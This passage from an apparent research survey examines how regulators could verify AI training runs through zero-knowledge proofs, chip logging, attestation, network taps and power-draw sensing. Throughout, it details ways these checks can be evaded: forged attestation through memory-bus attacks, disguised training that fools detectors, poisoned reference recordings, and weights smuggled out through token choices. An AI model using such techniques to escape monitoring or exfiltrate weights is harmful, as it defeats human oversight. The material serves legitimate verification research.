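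They aim to have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months (mid-2029) and expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Thirteen open problems remain. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculations of a language model in the chips' own floating-point format, which nobody has done even for a model with a million weights. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

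The blueprint doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. These include some of the leading open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The specification describes a computation fixed in advance, but the router's choices depend on the data. The developer would have to commit to those choices at every step and prove that they were correct, including how ties were broken.

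Reinforcement learning is missing too. The developer would have to account for every attempt and its reward, as in a rerun, but would do so with a proof. If another model assigns the rewards, that model's training history must also be verified. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding, where a simple program can check the answers. The kinds of training that are hardest to write rules for would then come last.

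### A faithful run of a forbidden design

A developer could write a specification for a forbidden architecture, commit to it, follow it exactly and pass every check described so far. The verifier would learn that the run matched a secret document, without learning whether the document complied with the rule. For a limit on designs, the developer has to prove something further about the specification itself:

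$$H(S)=h_S\quad\text{and}\quad R(S)=\text{permitted}$$

Here S is the secret specification, h_S is the hash the developer committed to, and R is a public program that applies the rule. Both proofs have to refer to the same hash. Otherwise, the developer could show a harmless specification to the rule checker and train with a different one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for such a proof. Their claims can cover the structure of the specification, including the type of training and the absence of a phase such as reinforcement learning. They don't work out a rule for architectures, but a cap on opaque depth would be a natural candidate. R would run a depth calculator on the specification and report only that the model complies, so the verifier wouldn't learn the exact depth. A developer whose design exceeded the cap couldn't produce a valid proof.

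This proof should take very little computation, because it covers a short document and involves no training. Hashing a 20-kilobyte specification would take about 2.3 million equations, or roughly two seconds on one chip at the speed assumed in the blueprint. Calculating the depth would add to that, but the developer has to do it only once per specification.

If the regulator had a list of approved designs instead, it could publish the root of a Merkle tree of their hashes. The developer would prove that its specification was in the tree without revealing which design it used. The regulator would have to see every design before approving it, though, so this would hide only the developer's choice.

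The harder part is making sure the specification contains everything needed to check the rule. The blueprint's published format lists layers in order but doesn't record whether two layers share weights, which is needed to check a ban on loops but not a cap on depth. The specification also covers only training. The serving code could add a forbidden loop, so it would need its own specification and proof.

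Secrecy also makes exceptions harder to grant. An unusual but harmless operation might push a model over the cap, and no outside expert could inspect the design to find out why. If the developer committed to the specification as a Merkle tree, it could show the expert that one operation and keep the rest private. The regulator would also have to fix its questions in advance. Otherwise, it could ask whether the depth was below 10,000, then 9,000, and so on until it found the exact depth.

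Some rules limit a running total, such as the amount of computation or the number of steps spent on reinforcement learning. In the blueprint, the proof of each step updates a counter and checks it against the limit:

$$C_t=C_{t-1}+c_t,\qquad C_t\le C_{\max}$$

where c_t is the amount that step t adds. For computation, the specification fixes the cost of each step and the network record shows how many steps there were, so the total is easy to confirm. A count of reinforcement learning steps is less secure if the verifier samples only some of the proofs, because a false entry could sit between two samples. It would probably be safer to put the schedule of phases in the specification and have R check it before the run. Even then, a condition such as "reasonable" training on the chain of thought is too vague for R to apply.

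### Certifying the finished model

A developer could also prove something about the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the finished model is to the optimum. This is easier to apply to simple models, which have a well-defined best set of weights, than to large neural networks.

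Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, certify how well a language model scores on a test. The developer and the auditor first agree on a public architecture and a scoring rule, such as the average loss. The developer then commits to the weights. Only after that does the auditor choose the test passages, so the developer can't tune the model to them. Finally, the developer proves that

$$v=\mathcal{L}(f_{A,\theta}(S))$$

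where f is the model with the declared architecture A and the committed weights θ, S is now the set of test passages, ℒ is the scoring rule and v is the score.

The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof leaves out the gradients and the optimizer. For passages of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations, so a proof of a complete model would take somewhat longer.

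The certificate shows that the committed weights work in the declared architecture. As with the memorization tests on checkpoints, a good score is some evidence about the design but none about the training method. The score would be just as valid if the developer had used a forbidden reward or trained the model to imitate a forbidden model. Liang and colleagues also make the architecture public, while the blueprint keeps it secret.

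zkLLMPoT would be more useful for a rule that requires a test result. A company could prove that its model met a safety threshold on passages the regulator chose, without handing over the weights. Tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning would be harder to certify, because the model has to write long texts, and the developer would have to prove all of that writing.

### When a false statement passes

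Even if the cryptography is sound, a mistake in the checking program can let a developer prove a false statement. Suppose a developer has committed to a weight of 4 and the input is 3, so the correct output is 12. The program should check that the multiplication is correct and that the weight matches the commitment. If the programmer forgot the second check, a developer who wanted an output of 15 could supply a weight of 5, and the proof would pass because 5 times 3 is 15.

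Xia and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a modified version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output. The code rejected shortened inputs, corrupted intermediate results and incomplete weight files. But it didn't tie the weights' values to the claim, so proofs still passed after someone changed the weights. A verifier who saw only the proofs could not have detected the change, because the weights are supposed to be hidden.

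A correct proof can also mislead someone who infers too much from it. Xia and colleagues cite the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider keeps a model's declared architecture and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof passes because the declared operations did run. A proof of the whole training process would make this attack harder, because the developer would have to reach these weights through the declared steps. A certificate for a finished checkpoint doesn't have that protection, although a demanding test might expose the model's weakness.

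In the blueprint, the verifier has to trust one public checking program and eight specialized circuits for operations such as multiplication, division and square roots. Anyone could inspect them, which is an advantage over proprietary chips when rival states are involved. But different chips add and round in different ways, so each type currently needs its own hand-built version, and each new version could introduce a mistake. An error in the software that translates training code into a specification would be less dangerous, because it would make an honest developer's proof fail but wouldn't help a dishonest developer's proof pass.

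*Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a Manifund funding request from one of the blueprint's authors, proposes checking parts of the protocol in Lean and Rocq, two languages for computer-checked mathematics. The project will start with limits on computation, so proofs about designs would come later. According to the request, the project is most likely to fail by finding only secure protocols that are too expensive, or affordable ones that attackers can break. Cankaya prefers to check the records on isolated machines for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" for evaluating evidence if they mature.

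## What can chips and network devices record about a run?

A developer can prepare a convincing record of a run that never took place, unless something outside its control recorded what the hardware was doing at the time. In 2023, Shavit proposed that the chips themselves record this activity. Later proposals instead use a separate processor beside the chip or devices on the network cables.

### Snapshots of the weights

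A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards. Each chip holds one shard and updates it at every step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs it) occasionally freezes the chip, copies the shard to the developer's storage and hashes it. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The firmware takes these snapshots at random times, because a developer who knew when the next one was due could swap in innocuous weights just before it.

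Later, the developer must provide the shard behind each hash and a training record that leads to it. The verifier reruns part of that record, as in proof-of-learning. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so the record of a different run has practically no chance of leading to the same shard by accident. A developer might still deliberately construct a false record that leads to the shard, a problem Shavit leaves unsolved.

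To find out how often the chips need to take snapshots, suppose a run uses n of a developer's C chips and each chip takes f snapshots a day on average. The chance that a randomly inspected chip has a snapshot of the run from the past 30 days is

$$q=\frac{n}{C}\left(1-e^{-30f}\right)$$

Shavit's estimate of 771 inspections a year assumes that the run occupies 314 of the 100,000 chips for a year and that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days. The formula gives these results for other intervals:

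| Average time between a chip's snapshots | Chips in the run with a snapshot from the past 30 days | Inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost 100% | 732 |
| 10 days | 95% | 771 |
| 30 days | 63% | 1,160 |
| 100 days | 26% | 2,830 |

Taking snapshots more often than every ten days gains very little, and each one may hold up all the other chips in the run.

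Those figures are for catching an entire forbidden run. A forbidden phase within a permitted run could be much shorter. If 10,000 chips each take a snapshot every ten days, they take about 1,000 a day in total, so one hour of hidden reinforcement learning would leave about 42 snapshots that the declared record can't explain. The developer might suppress the reports of those snapshots, and the verifier would then have to rely on the logs of chips it inspects. If it inspects 100 chips, the chance that any of them took a snapshot during that hour is about 34 percent.

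An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering, either at the data center or at a neutral site. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The firmware also has to know where in memory the weights are, which depends on the training code. Shavit suggests logging the compiled code along with the weights, so that the verifier can match the compiled code to the developer's source code. For checking a rule on designs, the compiled code could be more useful than the weights, because it contains the operations the chip was performing. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which the firmware can't easily tell apart from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips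 from logging, so the snapshots can only show that no forbidden run took place on the remaining chips.

### What a signed report covers

The verifier needs to know that the chips are running the unaltered logging firmware. More generally, it would like evidence of which program a machine ran. A trusted execution environment can provide this evidence through attestation.

When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that a chain of certificates links to the manufacturer. The AI chip issues its own report. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a verifier checks an NVIDIA chip's report by following the certificates back to NVIDIA, reading which driver and firmware versions the chip is using, and requesting the reference values for those versions from NVIDIA. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*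 (2026), the chip releases the session's encryption keys only after these checks succeed.

The signed hash identifies the software but doesn't show what it does. A program that trains a forbidden looped model gets a signature as valid as any other. The startup hash may not distinguish a looped model from a standard one. If a training program reads the number of times to run each layer from a settings file that it opens after startup, the hash would be the same whether the number was one or five.

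Developers can close that gap by logging what the program loads later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on this by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY Lab's approach, the hardware keys sign the initial software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data loaded for training. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that these files produced the model, and can read the files to check whether the design complies.

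A developer that wants to keep the files private could run a checking program inside the protected environment. The program would read the training specification, apply the rule and sign a certificate that the design is permitted. This does the same job as a zero-knowledge proof about the specification and takes much less computation, but the verifier has to trust the hardware instead of the mathematics.

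Attestation also may not show which machine a verifier is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could pass a client a genuine machine's report while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A verifier who accepts reports over a network would need other evidence that the reports came from the chips doing the training.

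### What current chips support

Hardware support has grown quickly. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA's version was still in early access and worked only within a single server. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can also encrypt the fast links between chips. Its Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack, which VentureBeat describes as 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors and all the links between them.

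A run on 10,000 chips would fill about 139 such racks, so the verifier would need to combine reports from all of them. Even within one rack, treating the dozens of chips and switches as a single system is a challenge, according to a talk on NVIDIA's attestation at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026).

### When the developer owns the machine

Cloud customers use trusted execution environments to protect their data from other software on the machine and from the cloud company's administrators. They still rely on the company to keep attackers away from the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that manufacturers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks to make these environments faster. That weakness matters in verification because the party under suspicion may have physical access to the hardware.

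In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they observed traffic between the processor and its memory and recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. They could then run work on an NVIDIA chip outside the protected environment and still pass attestation. The attack worked through the ordinary processor beside the AI chip. *C8s* (2026) describes that processor as the trust anchor for the AI chip's attestation.

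In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed an attack that uses a small, cheap device to make a server treat old data in its memory as current. The device takes minutes to install. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's system and to interfere with protected environments on AMD's.

The manufacturers don't promise protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail didn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, also excludes physical attacks from its security claims.

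A developer that owns its data center could attest to a permitted training program while running a forbidden one. Shavit anticipated that someone with unlimited physical access could defeat attestation, but expected most such attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. Devices that attach to the memory and can be removed afterward may leave much less evidence. The verifier would need seals or cameras around the whole server before the run began.

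Attestation is more useful when the developer rents its chips from a cloud company that the regulator trusts. The developer then has no physical access to the chips, and the cloud company would have to take part in the fraud. Petrie and Aarne similarly think this kind of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat it would be hard to hide.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

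Petrie and Aarne propose two additions to each AI chip or group of chips. One is a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the AI chip to check whether its work follows agreed rules. The other is a secure enclosure that reveals tampering or, in a stricter version, disables the chip in response. The guarantee processor can issue a signed certificate of compliance without revealing the underlying data. Its design can be public, since it contains none of the AI chip's trade secrets.

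They favor building the guarantee processor into the network card, which connects the AI chip to other servers. All data to and from those servers would pass through the processor, so it could record how the chips work together. A single chip mostly multiplies matrices, so its activity alone reveals little about the model.

Their worked example counts the operations that contributed to a model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice.

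The guarantee processors avoid this by keeping a log with a separate entry for every chip. Each processor starts with its own count at zero and attaches its whole log to any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed. A's log would then have 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips is about 30 megabytes.

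A developer might try to split a large run into smaller ones by exporting the results of one and importing them into the next as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to inspect any large amount of incoming data before the chips can use it, or else impose a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who chained ten runs would spend more than two years waiting.

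To check compliance with rules about designs, each guarantee processor would log a compute graph, a list of the operations the chips performed and the data that passed between them. Software on the server would declare each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random part of the result. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's work.

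Because the log covers what the chips did, it can handle mixture-of-experts models, which the zero-knowledge blueprint doesn't yet cover. A cap on opaque depth could probably use much the same bookkeeping as the operation count, since a result's depth depends on the depth of its inputs and on the operation that combines them.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that recording the full graph would produce 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or one gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. Over a 100-day run, that comes to about 8.6 petabytes, so the processors would have to summarize their logs as they went. Software for recognizing reinforcement learning in such a log doesn't exist yet, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that exploring the more sophisticated checks would take ten or more person-years.

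The guarantee processor also needs reliable access to the AI chip's memory to check the declared operations. A network card can read that memory, but an attacker might falsify the data in transit. NVIDIA might also have to change its existing protections, which block outside devices from reading the memory.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers build the guarantee processor into new AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development. Adding it to existing hardware might take two to four years if all goes well. They think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though doing so unnoticed on thousands of devices would be much harder.

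### Fingerprinting the traffic

Network taps don't require any changes to the AI chips. A passive tap on an optical cable splits off some of the light, so a second device can read the same signal without slowing the first. That device hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the data and has to produce it if the verifier challenges a hash.

What a tap can establish depends on where it is:

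- At the edge of the data center, it captures training data and code coming in, and finished weights or answers to users going out. Almost nothing about the training itself passes this point.
- On the cables to storage, it captures the datasets that the chips read and the checkpoints that they save.
- On the cables between servers, it captures gradients and the model's internal states.

Taps inside the data center are much more informative for checking a design, because a false record would have to match hashes of real checkpoints and gradients. But the cables there carry far more data, so the verifier would probably record random samples. Inside a rack, chips mostly communicate over copper, which can't be split passively, so a tap there needs active electronics and help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters.

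The cost of a tap also depends on where it is placed. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01 percent of the monitored facility's cost, and optical taps inside it roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data center, that is under $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* notes that the taps work only if they intercept all or nearly all communication with the AI chips. A hidden radio or a signal sent through the power lines would bypass them.

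### A gateway that neither side controls

The verifier might build a tap that steals the developer's secrets, and the developer might tamper with a tap to hide traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device designed to address both risks at the edge of a data center.

Each data packet has header fields that the sender can fill fairly freely, so a developer could hide messages in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. If either side chose the numbers, it could hide messages in them too, so each side's equipment commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

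A processor supplied by the verifier then hashes the contents. An optical splitter on its outgoing cable gives the developer a copy of everything it sends, and the developer recalculates the hashes to check that the processor sends nothing else. The developer's own equipment retransmits the hashes, in case the verifier's processor has hidden a signal in the light or the timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the developer hasn't altered them. The splitters are simple optical parts with no software, so both sides can inspect them.

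The main remaining leak is in the text a model writes for users. When software picks among several likely next words, small rounding differences give a cheater some freedom to choose. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these choices could hide about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second and smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns of the text would remove most of that freedom. Faked hardware failures could carry only about one kilobit a day.

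Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave it to later stages of verification to determine whether a workload is allowed.

The gateway could still help show that a deployed model is the declared one. If a developer secretly trained a forbidden model in the data center and served it to users, its answers would pass through the gateway, and a rerun with the declared model would probably give different text. But a developer that used the forbidden model only inside the data center might never send out anything suspicious.

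### Could rival states trust one chip?

Petrie and Aarne's plan for treaties between states requires a guarantee processor that all sides trust. They propose publishing its design and comparing it with scans of processors taken at random from the production line. They also suggest using programmable chips, whose regular structure makes changes easier to spot, or installing three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. Baker and colleagues suggest similar measures for network taps, such as simple, open-source designs vetted by both sides, though they expect this to be challenging.

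Cankaya argues against this approach in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the working paper with the sample treaty rules. Researchers have altered a chip's behavior by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon. This leaves the layout intact and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

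AI chips would be far harder to vet than anything those specialists tried to vet. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's protected mode, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Even a perfect inspection of the guarantee processor wouldn't make the AI chip's own reports trustworthy.

Cankaya would instead have each side bring devices that it alone trusts, and have the devices check each other. Challenged work could be rerun in the same way. The verifier's small, simple device gives an ordinary AI chip the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't just return the expected answer. The small device then compares the chip's output with the claimed result. The developer runs a parallel setup, and the two setups have to agree before any result leaves the building.

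The two sides' devices need different suppliers and different software, because an attacker could exploit a shared flaw in both at once. Cankaya also assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously. The devices can expose a forbidden run but can't stop it, whereas a guarantee processor could shut down the chip.

Cross-checking seems the better choice between rivals for now. It works with existing AI chips and doesn't depend on solving a problem that arms control researchers failed to solve for decades. The two approaches overlap, since Petrie and Aarne's three processors from different manufacturers are a form of cross-checking. But a majority vote is less safe because it can hide a disagreement that should have led to an investigation.

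Cross-checking works best when the answer is simple. Two independent devices can easily confirm that a model is on a whitelist. Deciding whether a new architecture belongs on the list takes judgment. Cankaya would leave that decision to inspection software, possibly including AI agents, running on isolated machines inside the developer's facility.

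## What do power draw and other physical signals reveal?

A verifier who doesn't trust the developer's chips can measure the electricity going into them. Heat, magnetic fields and the time an operation takes can also carry information about the computation. Security researchers call these signals side channels and mostly study them as a way to steal secrets. A verifier could clamp a sensor around a power cable in an existing data center, and the readings would never pass through the developer's hardware or software.

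### The rhythm of a training step

In each training step, the chips first calculate the model's predictions (the forward pass) and then the gradient (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way back and only one on the way forward. The chips then exchange gradients, and many of their arithmetic units sit idle until the exchange finishes. Finally, they run the optimizer update, which mainly moves numbers in and out of memory. Power is high during the two passes and falls during the exchange and the update. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, also shows a regular drop in power whenever the software saved a checkpoint.

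All the chips in a large run do this together, so their swings add up. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts at full load and 100 when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that if 100,000 of them switched between the two at once, the load on the grid would change by 66.7 megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes hardware for smoothing these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load at the end of a step. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes a short spike during the exchange, but *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (2025) shows regular drops in the power measured for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. If a run covers several sites, each site shows the same rhythm.

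Power swings from data centers are large enough to confuse grid engineers. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion noticed swings about every 2.5 seconds and at first took them for a stability problem. A year of measurements showed that they came from the cycle of work in data centers.

Power draw is usually less regular when a chip is serving users than when it is training a model. The chip reads a prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then writes the answer one token at a time at lower power. Requests normally start and finish at different times, which blurs this pattern. But if many requests start together and have answers of similar length, they also finish together, and the power rises and falls regularly, as it does in training.

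### Three places for a sensor

| Sensor | Readings per second | What it can register | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own counters | 1 | Power, temperature, memory use and data transfers of one chip | The developer's software could falsify the readings |
| A clamp on the chip's power cable | Up to 10 million | The separate phases of a training step | The verifier needs a sensor at every chip it wants to check |
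| A meter on the building's supply | 2 or more | The rhythm of the largest run | Individual chips disappear in the total |

A chip's own counters can indicate whether it is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip and distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised the training in 20 ways. When the training ran on several chips of one server, a detector built without examples of the disguise still caught at least 99.6 percent of it. On a single chip, the rate fell as low as 43 percent for disguises that exploited knowledge of how the detector worked. These results assume that the readings are genuine, so the chip would need a protected way to deliver them.

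An external sensor avoids that problem but picks up less the farther it is from the chip. A chip's power draw can change within microseconds, but the power supplies spread that change over roughly 50 milliseconds before it reaches the building's supply. A building meter would therefore gain little from taking thousands of readings a second.

### Energy and the amount of computing

Every operation uses energy, so a meter might seem to settle how much computing took place. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work could hide in that uncertainty. If a developer declares C operations, the energy reading allows at most this many hidden ones:

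$$C_{\text{hidden}}\le\frac{(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})\,C+\Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could need, and r_hidden is the least a hidden one could need. ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used by everything else, such as fans and idle circuits. Suppose a declared operation needs between 1 and 1.4 units of energy and a hidden one needs 0.5. Ten declared operations would then need between 10 and 14 units, and that 4-unit range is enough for eight hidden operations even if ΔE is zero. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

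In measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case amount of hidden work was 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to match the declared energy hid at least 41 percent. The worst case fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions, which included rerunning the declared work under the same conditions. A power meter alone is therefore a poor check on a computing limit, though it could be a useful addition to reruns.

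### Recognizing training on one chip

Researchers have had more success inferring what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. Each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, served text and went through three kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA. They made ten recordings of each model on each task, 680 in total, and another 250 recordings of 25 non-AI workloads. Each recording lasted five seconds.

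The detector first decides whether a recording contains AI work, then whether that work is training or serving. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it hadn't been trained on. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits the update, so the current dips and varies at different frequencies than during the forward and backward passes.

Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected the accuracy. That leaves about 39,000 readings a second, or 78 kilobytes a second at two bytes per reading, which a verifier could collect from many chips.

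Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, all of which slowed the training, by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the detector on each disguise after fitting it to recordings of the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training, except when the developer mixed LoRA updates, which are short because they change few weights, into a lot of ordinary serving. In that case it caught only 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current raised this to at least 98 percent. They designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may do worse against an untested one.

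### Following the rhythm from outside

A verifier may not get access to individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a slow meter on a building's supply would be enough to detect training. The researchers, who also calculated the energy limits, had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. Its main workload used 90 percent of the peak power and was either serving users or a training run with steps of about a second. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background.

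Real steps vary in length, because chips heat up, network links become congested, and one slow chip can delay all the others. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of the simulated runs when the rhythm was steady and only 23 percent when it drifted substantially. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow drifting tones. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

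$$V=\frac{1}{36}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36}L_{k_j,j}-\sum_{j=2}^{36}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Here k_j is the number of the frequency chosen in frame j, and L is the natural logarithm of its strength relative to the frame's median. A frequency 20 times as strong as the median adds 3.0 to the sum, and moving to a neighboring frequency subtracts 1. A path can follow a training run's tone as it drifts. Serving spreads its power over many frequencies, so no path gets a high score.

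The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at a facility that only served users. To avoid this, the researchers combine the evidence from successive windows. If p is the share of training-free windows that score at least as high as the new one, they multiply a running total by

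$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated ones. A window that beats all of them multiplies the total by about 35, so two in a row are enough. A middling window, with p at 0.5, multiplies it by 0.7.

Of the eight ways the researchers tried to hide the rhythm, only large variations in the amount of work per step often succeeded. The most effective version concealed training in 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of runs that used it within a day, with about a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. In an experiment with a 30-million-weight language model, this version also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same loss, because uneven steps made learning less efficient.

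A battery between the meter and the chips could flatten the load without slowing the training. The verifier would then have to put a meter on the chips' side of the battery, or on the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the chips' power draw. Honest developers may also install such equipment to meet utilities' limits on power swings. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that one utility, Southern Company, limits a facility's swings at these frequencies to 10 megawatts. A flat load is therefore not evidence of cheating, and a building meter may be least useful where utilities set the strictest limits on swings.

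### Comparing the current with declared work

In November, Kimpson (2026) took a different approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. The verifier therefore doesn't need to predict how a developer might disguise its training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip running a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing text and idling.

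Kimpson disguised training in five ways: alternating it with serving, running both at once, disturbing the timing of the training steps, padding the steps, and limiting the chip's power. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is quite uncertain.

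The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, which has to come from the developer's chip, so the developer may be able to train during the recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the permitted windows in part of the reference scored above it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in that part made training just over 5 percent of the total. This raised the threshold, and the detector then missed every window of the best-hidden training run. Permitted work set off no extra alarms, and undisguised training still triggered the alarm more than 99 percent of the time, so testing the detector on either one wouldn't have exposed the problem.

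An honest mistake can have the same effect. The detector missed all 188 episodes when idling was absent from the recordings it was trained on but present in those used to set its threshold. A verifier should control what runs during the recording and test the detector with hidden training that closely resembles permitted work. It should also record on several days, because a detector using a short reference recording from one day flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

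### What an alarm means

The three studies' detectors look for different things, so their findings on whether power draw can reveal training need not conflict. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector compares a recording with examples of training, the building-level method looks for a steady rhythm, and Kimpson's detector measures how far the current departs from what is expected for the declared work. None of them can show that a model is learning.

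The October study demonstrates this with five simulated loads that aren't training:

- a complete training step whose result the program discards
- gradient calculations with no update
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches back and forth
- user requests that arrive in regular bursts

Three classifiers that had perfectly separated ordinary training from serving all labeled each of these loads as training in at least 97 percent of traces. A better classifier wouldn't help, because any detector has to treat workloads with the same power trace alike. A faster sensor wouldn't reveal that the result is discarded either, because the chip still carries out the whole update first. Kimpson found the same on a real chip, where the detector flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates. The detector also signaled an alarm 99.8 percent of the time during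 non-AI work. This was correct because the work was undeclared, but it wasn't evidence of training.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and doesn't by itself establish a violation.

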